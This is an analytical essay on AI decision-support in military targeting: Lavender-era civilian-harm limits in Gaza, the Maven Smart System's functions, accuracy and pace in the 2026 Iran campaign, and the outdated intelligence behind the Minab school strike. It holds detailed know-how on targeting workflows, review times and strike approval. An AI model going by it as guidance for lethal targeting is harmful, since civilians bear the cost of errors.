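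The public evidence on how targets were reviewed is therefore limited. Two investigations describe checks on some junior targets that could not have caught a wrongly identified man. Both relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people, and neither can show how common such checks were. The range of review times, from three minutes to five hours, suggests that 20 seconds was not the standard for every target.

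### When the rules allow the harm

Even a perfect identity check would not have protected the people living with a militant. +972 Magazine's sources said that early in the war officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect. The limit later fell to five, then rose again. Before the war the military generally bombed only senior commanders at home, but after 7 October it treated every member of Hamas's armed wing as a possible target.

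One officer gave the example of a suspect at home with ten civilians. Suppose the military carries out 1,000 strikes on such houses, each killing everyone inside, and misidentifies the suspect in 100 of them. The strikes kill 10,000 bystanders and 100 misidentified suspects. Perfect identification would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 1,100 people, but the other 9,000 bystanders would still die. A limit of five civilians per strike would rule out all 1,000 strikes if staff correctly estimated the number of people in each house. B. said that the five-civilian limit made attacks "really difficult" because officers couldn't bomb a house with the whole family inside.

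Other reports give similar limits. Dwoskin cites a limit of about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, and a limit of 20 from a New York Times report. The Palestinian Information Center (2026), a partisan outlet, summarised an October 2026 Haaretz investigation which found that some strikes could go ahead without senior approval when staff expected harm to 20 civilians. By comparison, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The usual limit for a low-level commander was zero.

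The military says that it assesses the expected harm and military advantage of each strike individually, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. A limit could be compatible with this if officers still weighed each strike below it, but the sources said that officers did not. If the sources are right, the limit replaced the judgement that a reasonable commander is supposed to make. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who published a legal analysis of Lavender in 2026, argue in the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026) that the system violates international humanitarian law.

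Any limit also depends on the estimate staff compare it with. A soldier told Dwoskin about a program used to plan strikes on about 50 buildings. It divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people thought to live in the district, and showed green if this occupancy figure was 25% or less. Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and 2,400 phones are connected. The program shows 24%, so the building is green and goes to a commander for a decision. But if only 60% of the people still there have a working phone, 4,000 people remain and the true figure is 40%. Children often don't have phones, and batteries run out in a war. Even if the district average is correct, every family in a particular building may have stayed.

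In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary, which is named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage and based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. One officer recalled hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, sometimes hearing a television or a crying baby, and approved the bombing anyway. He did not lack information that more time or better software could have given him. Abraham and Szor attribute the deaths to orders and policy rather than to departures from them. Some of the film's testimony had already appeared in Abraham's articles, however, so the 24 soldiers cannot be counted as entirely separate from the six officers.

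Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that intelligence and casualty estimates were only inputs to those decisions. Their caution is reasonable, since an intelligence officer may not know which strikes a commander later refused, but it doesn't apply to an officer who describes giving the clearance. And if the estimates were only inputs, commanders are responsible for the outcome, which is largely what the film-makers argue.

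In *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*, Eichner (2026) interviewed a reserve colonel who described several stages of approval. He said that staff reject a target if there is any uncertainty, and that aircrew can delay a strike or use a smaller bomb. He also denied that anyone had approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians, but he had not seen the film. He placed pilots at the fourth stage of the process, so he can speak about what happens in the cockpit but is less likely to know how long an analyst spent on a name.

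There is better public evidence about the rules than about Lavender's accuracy, because several outlets report similar limits and officers can describe an order without knowing how an algorithm works. The written orders would show who set the limits and when they applied, which the total number of deaths can't. Ben Daniel cites reports that Israeli military officials accepted a total of around 70,000 in January 2026, but that figure includes fighters and doesn't separate mistaken strikes from those that killed the intended person.

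Ben Daniel argues that the software made the policy possible on this scale, and +972 Magazine's sources say much the same. Investigating a few dozen senior commanders by hand was manageable, but investigating tens of thousands of junior members was not. A limit on civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. If 20 civilian deaths are allowed per target, the rules permit up to 1,000 deaths for 50 targets and up to 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population, for 37,000 targets. The actual toll was far lower, but rules about individual strikes could not have identified the total as a problem.

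A shortage of approved targets had limited the bombing before the list grew. According to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, cited by Ben Daniel, the chief of staff told the cabinet about two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it hadn't struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets.

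## The Maven Smart System and the pace of the 2026 Iran campaign

The US war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, hit more than 1,000 targets. Its staff used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built mainly by the American company Palantir. In Gaza in 2023, a shortage of approved targets limited the early Israeli bombing. Maven helps staff avoid such a shortage by preparing targets much faster, but people still have to check them.

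### One target and six functions

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because analysts couldn't keep up with the footage. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, gives the example of five people who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, podcast interview, 2026).

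The Smart System grew out of that project and does far more than search video. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), lists six functions that define an AI decision-support system and uses Maven as its main example. The table follows a hypothetical target, a truck-mounted missile launcher near the Iranian coast, through all six.

| Function | What the software does | What happens to the launcher |
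|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and links it in one store | A satellite image, drone video and an intercepted radio message arrive from the same valley |
| Generate | Produces information suited to each user's job | A program marks a vehicle as a possible launcher and suggests which unit could hit it |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and arrange the order of work | A targeting officer sets up a screen showing only launchers within range of her units |
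| Automate | Carries out routine steps after a decision | Once she approves the target, software writes the order to fire in the right format |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the information they are cleared to see | An allied headquarters sees the launcher but not the intercepted message |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | The order goes straight to the artillery's command system |

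The functions overlap in practice; sharing, for example, happens throughout. Once the officer approves the target, very little slows the order down. Staff used to retype such orders from one system into another, which was slow and caused mistakes but also gave another person a chance to notice strange coordinates.

### What each kind of AI adds

Computer vision is software that picks out and labels objects in images. Manson describes a demonstration in which it labelled the motorbikes and baskets in a James Bond chase through a market. In the example, the software would put a box around the launcher, but it could not show the officer whether the crew had abandoned the launcher or whether a family was sheltering next to it.

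Maven takes in about 179 data feeds, according to Manson. Data fusion combines what different sources have recorded about the same place. If a radio message from a missile unit comes from the spot where computer vision has found a truck, the truck is more likely to be a launcher. As with the nuclear warnings, this holds only if the two reports are independent.

Accounts differ on what the language model does. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon's suppliers combined Maven with Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. Commanders could then list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Manson says that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in imagery.

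Both accounts can be true if the model worked from objects that analysts or other programs had already identified. Even then, the model would have influenced which targets a commander looked at first. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other AI companies. Staff who had learned what Claude tended to get wrong may therefore have to learn this again for a different model.

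The commander sees the result on a common map that marks friendly units, possible targets and no-strike zones. Clicking on a target shows its location and the options for attacking it. Klare quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that this single display replaced "eight or nine systems". *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the number as "six, eight, ten". A single display saves a lot of searching, but it also leaves staff with fewer separate systems to compare when something looks wrong.

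### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which said that human analysts correctly identified objects about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling below 30% in bad conditions. Nordot, a news site that summarised the report, said the technology was improving but still had a long way to go.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published newer accuracy figures for the version it used in Iran, which may well be much better. Accuracy also depends on where and when staff use the software. Manson recalls that in early 2022 the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that American staff had companies retrain them overnight. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. They noticed this during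 development, when exercises regularly let them see the software succeed or fail. In a war, staff may not find out for weeks, or ever, that a detection was wrong.

People review what Maven finds, so the error rate of the strikes also can't be calculated from the software's 60% accuracy alone. Suppose Maven marks 1,000 vehicles as launchers and 600 really are. A reviewer who judges 84% of vehicles correctly, whatever the software suggested, would keep 504 real launchers and 64 other vehicles, so about 11% of the approved targets would be wrong. If only 300 of the 1,000 were launchers, the same reviewer would keep 252 launchers and 112 other vehicles, and about 31% would be wrong.

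The reviewer is equally careful in both cases, but the list is worse in the second. Bad weather would probably make the reviewer less accurate too, and automation bias would let more mistakes through. A commander therefore needs to know how good the software's list was that day, as well as how good the reviewers are.

Evidence from actual strikes is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early use of Maven in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after the system's introduction. The version published by The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence of more accurate targeting. These findings count against the claim that AI made the strikes safer, but they don't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes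 in Somalia in 2017.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's speed comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys to crises at short notice and helped develop the system. Probasco found that the corps could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The 2003 cell handled urgent targets, and many regarded it as the most efficient in American military history.

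The corps reached that point through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. In the first exercise, in 2020, processing a single target took 743 minutes. An officer later told C4ISRNET that the time had fallen to less than a minute.

These are large gains, and Probasco's team watched one of the exercises and interviewed many of the people involved. But most of those people had helped to build or use the system, and practice targets have no civilians living nearby. The comparison also measured only how efficiently the two cells worked, not whether 20 people would catch as many wrong targets as 2,000.

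The comparison also does not transfer easily to a campaign fought largely from the air. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that the Army used Maven for artillery and missiles, and that planning air strikes is much more complicated because every mission needs aircraft, crews, weapons and often refuelling. The standard planning cycle for air strikes takes 72 hours. They found several newer digital tools in public reports on the Air Force, but none that appeared to manage the whole cycle.

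Use of Maven has nevertheless spread quickly. It had 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as space) had licences. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At least half of them therefore had less than nine months' experience with it, and many must have learned to use it during the war. The totals don't show how many users worked on targets, because logistics and other staff also use Maven.

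### How fast was the campaign?

The first day was by far the busiest of those for which there are figures.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 10 days | About 6,000 | 600 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 342 |

The ten-day figure is Manson's estimate, and Klare takes the 38-day total from a White House statement of 8 April. If both are right, the average over the remaining 28 days was about 250 a day. The White House counted more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, and maintained that every target was a legitimate military one. The New York Times and other news organisations reported that civilian facilities had also been destroyed.

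It is uncertain how much of this pace was due to AI. The Washington Post, quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), gave AI part of the credit for the first day's pace. Manson told Bateman that Maven was certainly part of it. But the 72-hour planning cycle suggests that AI doesn't explain all of the first day's pace. If planners followed that cycle, they began work on that day's planned air strikes at least three days before the war started, and some of the files were probably years old. AI is more likely to have mattered for moving targets and in the days that followed, when staff had to assess damage and choose what to hit next.

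### How long for each target?

If 20 people worked without a break for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, they would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes in total, or 28.8 minutes of one person's time per target. This is only an illustration, because the campaign's real staffing isn't public and Central Command surely had more than 20 people doing this work.

A second figure often quoted about Maven is 1,000 decisions an hour. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* calls this the ultimate goal, and Probasco describes it as something Army leaders hope firing units will achieve, so it is not a result anyone has achieved. It also includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one, so it is not a plan for 1,000 strikes an hour. If 20 people shared that many decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each.

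| Assumption | Person-time per target |
|---|---|
| 20 people, 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 28.8 minutes |
| 100 people, 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 144 minutes |
| 20 people, a cap of 300 strikes in 24 hours | 96 minutes |
| 20 people, 800 targets prepared before the war and not checked again | 144 minutes for each of the other 200 |
| 20 people, 800 prepared targets that each get a ten-minute recheck | 104 minutes for each of the other 200 |
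| 20 people, 1,000 decisions in one hour | 72 seconds |

Preparing targets before a war, when staff are not in a hurry, can make a thorough check much easier, but staff may later treat that old check as current. In the table, rechecking all 800 prepared targets takes 8,000 minutes, a little over a quarter of the team's day. The team has time for this, but a commander who wants as many strikes as possible on the first day may prefer to skip the recheck.

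The times in the table have to cover choosing the weapon, estimating the civilian damage and getting legal advice, as well as checking the target. Staff also spend time on targets they reject, so careful screening puts a team further behind a quota. If they reject one target for every one they strike, they have to review 2,000 to strike 1,000, and the 28.8 minutes per target fall to 14.4.

Extra reviewers help only with work that people can divide. If one commander has to approve all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, that commander has 86 seconds for each, however many analysts prepared the files. Sharing the approvals among ten commanders would give each more than 14 minutes per target, but some would be more junior and might know less about the wider campaign.

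At the later pace of about 250 strikes a day, the same 20 people would have 115 minutes per target. Averages can mislead, because staff may have only five minutes to check a launcher that is about to drive away, even on a quiet day. Still, the first day was unusual, and the United States chose when to start the campaign.

### Did the speed leave more time to judge?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing about ammunition supply, argue more directly that software can improve judgement, because staff can use the hours it saves either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives.

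Critics expect armed forces to choose the faster response. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, said that these systems mainly serve to generate as many military targets as possible, and that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review them. Klare cites Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that approval could become a formality. In Metacast's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project*, Manson points to a tension between promising a human in the loop and using AI to make decisions faster than a human can follow.

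Maven's supporters most often quote the reduction from 2,000 people to 20, which reflects a choice to cut staff instead of giving each target more time. With 2,000 people, the team in the first row of the table would have had 48 hours of work for each target instead of 28.8 minutes. Much of that work was searching and copying that people no longer need to do. But an army that wanted better judgement could keep, say, 200 of those people and give each target almost five hours.

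More direct evidence comes from Bloomberg's 2024 report, in which a senior targeting officer estimated that with Maven he could decide on 80 targets an hour instead of 30. That would cut his average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. He may have spent most of those two minutes looking for information that Maven now shows him, in which case he would lose little time for thinking, though he would gain none. Forty-five seconds is longer than the 20-second checks reported in Gaza, but still too short to find a second source.

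Military leaders also rewarded speed. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps and later Central Command, judged Maven's development team by how efficient it made targeting. Stanley described 13,000 targets in 38 days as "using AI at scale". Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

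All this supports the critics' view that the saved time mostly went into using fewer people and striking more targets. The evidence is weaker for the idea that strikes increase until human judgement is the bottleneck again, because other limits can come first. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will quickly use up their ammunition, and aircraft still depend on a 72-hour cycle. In Iran, targets ran short. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told the White House and Pentagon leaders that the list "had been mostly exhausted".

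When the supply of weapons or targets limits the pace of strikes, staff have time for slower checks without delaying the campaign, but their orders determine whether they use it. If targets run short, staff could also accept ones backed by weaker evidence, as Israeli officers reportedly did when they lowered Lavender's threshold. There is no public evidence that Central Command did this.

The Pentagon could largely settle the argument by publishing how many minutes people spent on each target and what share of targets they rejected, before and after Maven arrived. If both rose after Maven arrived, Cooper would have a strong case. Manson told Bateman that the time people had to make a decision is exactly the kind of information that needs to be public, but it has not yet been released.

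### What a commander can't see on the map

More time helps only if reviewers can see what is doubtful about a target. On a fused map, a launcher that three sensors confirmed a minute ago could look the same as one that a single satellite photographed yesterday.

Missing data is the hardest kind of uncertainty to notice. If no drone has flown over a village for a week, the map may look the same as if one had flown over this morning and detected nothing. An officer checking for civilians near the launcher could easily take the blank space to mean that none are there. Shading the areas that no sensor has recently covered would show her the difference.

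Combining sources can also hide disagreement between them. Suppose a program averages three sources' confidence scores that a truck is a launcher. Three scores of 80% average to 80%, and so do two scores of 100% and one of 40%. In the second case, someone should check what the third source detected, perhaps a fuel tank where the missile should be, but an officer who sees only the average can't tell that the sources disagree. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that AI classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, and that officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the system already does it.

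A shared database does keep air planners working from the same target list. They have often kept lists in separate spreadsheets, so a planner with an out-of-date copy might not know that a building had moved to the no-strike list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such mix-ups can kill civilians or friendly troops. A correction to a shared list reaches everyone at once, but so does a mistake, as the simulated Soviet attack did in 1979.

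Faster targeting also doesn't update old records. If 2% of the buildings on a list of 1,000 targets changed use each year, 20 entries would be wrong after one year and about 183 after ten. The school in Minab was inside a military compound until a wall separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

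Maven users can design their own displays, and an officer who builds one to get through targets quickly might leave out the dates of images and records, even though the system may well store them. A safer design would show the age of the oldest essential evidence next to the approve button and prevent users from removing it. For a building, that means showing when someone last checked what it was being used for, which may be long before the latest overhead image was taken.

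## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed at least 157 people, 123 of them children, according to Airwars (2026), which last updated its count in October. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and its building had once belonged to that base.

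The missiles seem to have gone where their operators sent them. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had labelled the school building itself as a military target, and that officers at Central Command then used the agency's data to create the coordinates. The newspaper cited people briefed on the military's preliminary findings. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

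### Why the death tolls differ

Iranian state media reported 168 dead within days of the strike. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. In July, a U.S. Senate letter (2026) repeated a figure of at least 175 that Iranian officials had given.

Part of the confusion came from the condition of the bodies. Rescuers could not identify about 40% of them at first, and many identifications required DNA tests. Confusion also arose because some early reports counted only pupils, while others counted everyone.

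Airwars looks for independent sources on each person instead of accepting an official's list as proof, and its minimum count includes only people it can name. It first confirmed 152 deaths, then raised the minimum to 157 as it found more evidence. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives Airwars' upper estimate as 168. The school taught both boys and girls, though many reports describe it as a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

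### Seven checks

At least seven things could have stopped the strike before anyone launched a missile.

| Check | What happened | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The DIA's target record | Still listed the building as part of a military base | Anonymous officials, speaking to several news organisations |
| Satellite images | Showed a wall, separate entrances and play areas for years | Strong, because anyone can examine commercial images |
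| An analyst's note | Recorded changes at the site in 2019, in a tool with no link to the target database | Anonymous officials, speaking to more than one news organisation |
| Database warnings | Marked intelligence on Iranian targets as out of date | Three anonymous sources, all speaking to CNN |
| Maven | Some staff expected it to flag old data | Anonymous officials, speaking to Bloomberg |
| The civilian harm team | Had reportedly shrunk from ten people to one, and did not review the site | Anonymous sources, speaking to Bloomberg; Central Command denied having only one person |
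| The approving commander | Allowed the strike | Very little about who this was or what they saw |

The seven checks at Minab weren't independent. The planners, the lawyers and the commander probably all worked from the DIA's label, so each could examine the file and find nothing wrong with it. If the checks had been independent and each had caught nine wrong targets in ten, only one wrong target in ten million would have got past all seven.

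### A record that nobody corrected

The school was easy to recognise from above. A wall separated it from the base. The Associated Press's *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) dates the wall to about 2017, while The New York Times puts the separation between 2013 and 2016. Workers also removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and covered the walls in blue and pink murals bright enough to see from space. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

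The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that an analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 and recorded them in a separate digital tool. That tool was not linked to the target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

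Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, whereas the Los Angeles Times describes someone who noticed changes at the site. A note about a new wall is a reason to look again, but one identifying the building as a school is a reason to take it off the target list. In both accounts, the people developing targets didn't know that a school was there.

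The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military had used seven-year-old images. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, entrances and murals were already there. The age of the images therefore can't be the whole explanation. Someone either misread them or never compared them with the label, which is an easy mistake when the building is already identified in the file.

Nobody had much incentive to look. Iran's navy had historically been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

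Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people.

### Warnings that the data were old

Central Command had warnings besides the analyst's note. According to Xinhua's summary of CNN's 7 July report, both MIDB and MARS clearly indicated that staff had to update information about Iranian targets before using it. Common Dreams, summarising the same report, adds that senior officials themselves received the warnings. A later CNN article by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

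CNN's sources described heavy pressure from Pentagon leaders to supply targets, both just before the war and for weeks after it began. Short of time, staff first updated the highest-priority targets, which were missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats to American forces. Many lower-priority targets, including the Minab site, still had old information attached when the war started.

Checking the launchers first was sensible, since a launcher can move within an hour and a naval base can't. But doing so didn't require anyone to strike the unchecked buildings on the first day.

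It is also unclear how specific the warnings were. A warning that applies to most targets in Iran doesn't help a commander find the one that is a school, though it does show that the commander can't yet rely on any of the targets it covers.

Reviewers should have checked the target again shortly before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they usually recheck targets chosen in advance during the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice anything odd, they can request a computer vision comparison of old and new images, pixel by pixel. The tool best suited to detecting a change is therefore used only after a person has noticed something. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had requested that comparison at Minab.

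It is also unclear whether Central Command requested formal vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If the command did request it, the vetting missed a school that appeared on online maps.

### What staff expected from Maven

Citing officials with direct knowledge of the inquiry, Bloomberg reported in September that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself (summarised by Kalinin, 2026, in the Ukrainian outlet Focus). *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, lists compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures the inquiry identified.

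If this is right, staff made an error of omission by assuming that a target's data were sound because Maven showed no warning about it. Linda Skitka's students relied on their computer aid in much the same way, but staff at Central Command may have been relying on a function Maven didn't have.

Bloomberg's account seems at first to conflict with CNN's, in which the databases did carry warnings. The warnings in MIDB and MARS may not have appeared on Maven's displays, so analysts saw a record without them while senior commanders heard about the problem another way. Or staff may have known that much of the data was old and trusted Maven to pick out the cases that mattered. A record of what appeared on users' screens that week would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

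The two explanations call for different remedies. Better software and training might have helped if analysts never saw a warning, but repeating the warning on another screen might not have helped if a commander had already seen it and gone ahead anyway.

### The civilian harm team

Bloomberg's sources also said that the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm mitigation teams by about 90%. They said the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one, and that nobody on it had checked the Minab site before the strike. Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for the command, had denied in March that only one person was assigned to the work, but he gave no other number.

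If the team had two weeks to go through 1,000 targets and worked 12 hours a day, one person would have about ten minutes for each target, and ten people dividing the work would have about 100. Ten minutes is enough to look up a building on an online map, which in this case would have revealed the school, but not enough to study how people use the building.

The cuts also affected the lists that staff check targets against. In 2022, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office for preventing civilian harm, which had a core staff of 30 the following year. Wes Bryant, who worked there from 2024, told Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew its no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites were out of date. The office discussed updating the lists, but that work stopped after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the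 office's size.

These cuts removed people whose job was to ask who might be inside a building, shortly before Central Command struck more than 1,000 targets in a day. But the DIA's label was already wrong before Hegseth took office, and by Bryant's account the no-strike lists were too. A former Pentagon official called the strike a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, which overstates their role.

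### AI or human error?

In March, early accounts mostly attributed the error to people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence mistake on the target list. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the lists. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources gave reliance on Maven a larger role.

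The accounts are mostly compatible, because the March ones explain how the school got onto the list and the September one helps explain why it stayed there. Analysts may have neglected the record for years, and staff under pressure may also have expected software to catch the neglect. A US official similarly told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

The evidence for the neglected record is stronger than the evidence for reliance on Maven. Several news organisations reported the outdated label, and satellite images show that it was wrong. The claim about what staff expected comes from one Bloomberg report. It is plausible, but some of the officials may prefer an explanation that blames software as well as their colleagues.

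Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The company did not write the DIA's label, so its claim about the data is consistent with every other account. But if the military's staff thought Maven would find such flaws and Palantir thought that was somebody else's job, nobody was looking for them. Palantir and Central Command both had reason to settle who was responsible for finding them before the war.

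Whether the second part of Palantir's statement is true depends on what counts as a cause. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify an existing failure even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. Lawfare similarly argues that AI can turn bad data into bad results faster, on a larger scale and with more confidence than the data justify. At Minab, an old label could have looked authoritative on a modern map, even though an analyst would have questioned it on a worn index card.

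David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, has reportedly said he believes a human made the final call. This is very likely true, but it is consistent with every other explanation, since a person can make the final call with a false record in front of them and no time to question it.

Albergotti writes that AI would be unlikely to make this error, which goes further than what his sources said about the record. He has a point, since an internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But software finds such information only if someone sets it up to search for it. A program working from the official database would have identified the building as military.

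The least supported explanation is that an AI system chose the school by itself. The base was probably on a target list that American staff had built over decades, and computer vision mostly helps with moving or unknown targets.

It is harder to say what would have happened without Maven. The label would still have been wrong, and planners bombed the wrong building in Belgrade without any AI. But a slower staff might have had to shorten the first day's target list, and a low-priority building with ten-year-old information would have been a natural one to drop. Planning for the first day began well before the war, so Maven's effect on the length of the list may have been small.

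### Did commanders take feasible precautions?

Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applied in Iran as customary law. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written when only the preliminary findings were known, finds it difficult to reconcile the strike with that duty. The target was a fixed building, the information about it was years old, and ordinary satellite images showed that its use had changed.

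The law also presumes that a school is civilian when there is doubt about its use. This presumption gave the children at Minab little protection because the record gave planners no reason for doubt. The duty to verify matters more here, since a proper check would have raised doubt.

A defender of the commanders could reply that "feasible" depends on the circumstances. The commanders were about to start a war against an enemy with missiles that could kill American troops, and they put their limited time into finding those missiles. The US military also interprets the law as allowing commanders to rely on a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, because they can act only on the information they have.

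This would be a strong defence for a strike on a launcher that was about to fire, but it is much weaker for a strike on a building that had stood in the same place for years, in a war whose starting date the United States helped choose. Even a team of 20 would have had time to spend ten minutes rechecking each prepared target. If that was too much, commanders could have delayed strikes on the unchecked buildings until the second day.

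The site's low priority explains why staff hadn't updated its information, but it also makes it harder to argue that the strike couldn't wait. There was some reason to strike early, because President Trump had made Iran's navy a leading target and sailors might have left the base once the war began. That didn't justify skipping the ten-minute check.

Based on the public evidence, the military probably failed to take feasible precautions. A belief is less reasonable if the person holding it has been warned that the evidence for it is out of date. The conclusion about precautions could change if the inquiry finds that someone rechecked the site and had good reason to believe it was still military.

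Just Security also raises the question of whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second struck. Airwars quotes a teacher who remembered less than a minute between the two strikes. Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, and a Tomahawk flying at roughly 550 miles an hour needs almost two minutes to cover that distance. The second missile was therefore almost certainly in the air when the first hit, so the realistic chance to save the school came before launch.

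For this reason, the timing of the first missile matters less, although accounts of it also conflict. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites a provincial governor who put it at 10.45 a.m., an hour into the war. The same teacher put it at about 11.16, and a mother recalled a phone call from the school at 11, so the later time is more likely.

A failure to take precautions isn't necessarily a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show that someone intentionally directed an attack at a civilian object. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, though many of its allies have. Commanders can also be responsible for subordinates' crimes if they knew about them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. According to Just Security, this rule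 is unlikely to apply unless commanders had received a specific warning that the label was wrong.

CNN's later report brings the case closer to that line but not over it, because commanders who learned that their information was old had not necessarily learned that one of the buildings was a school.

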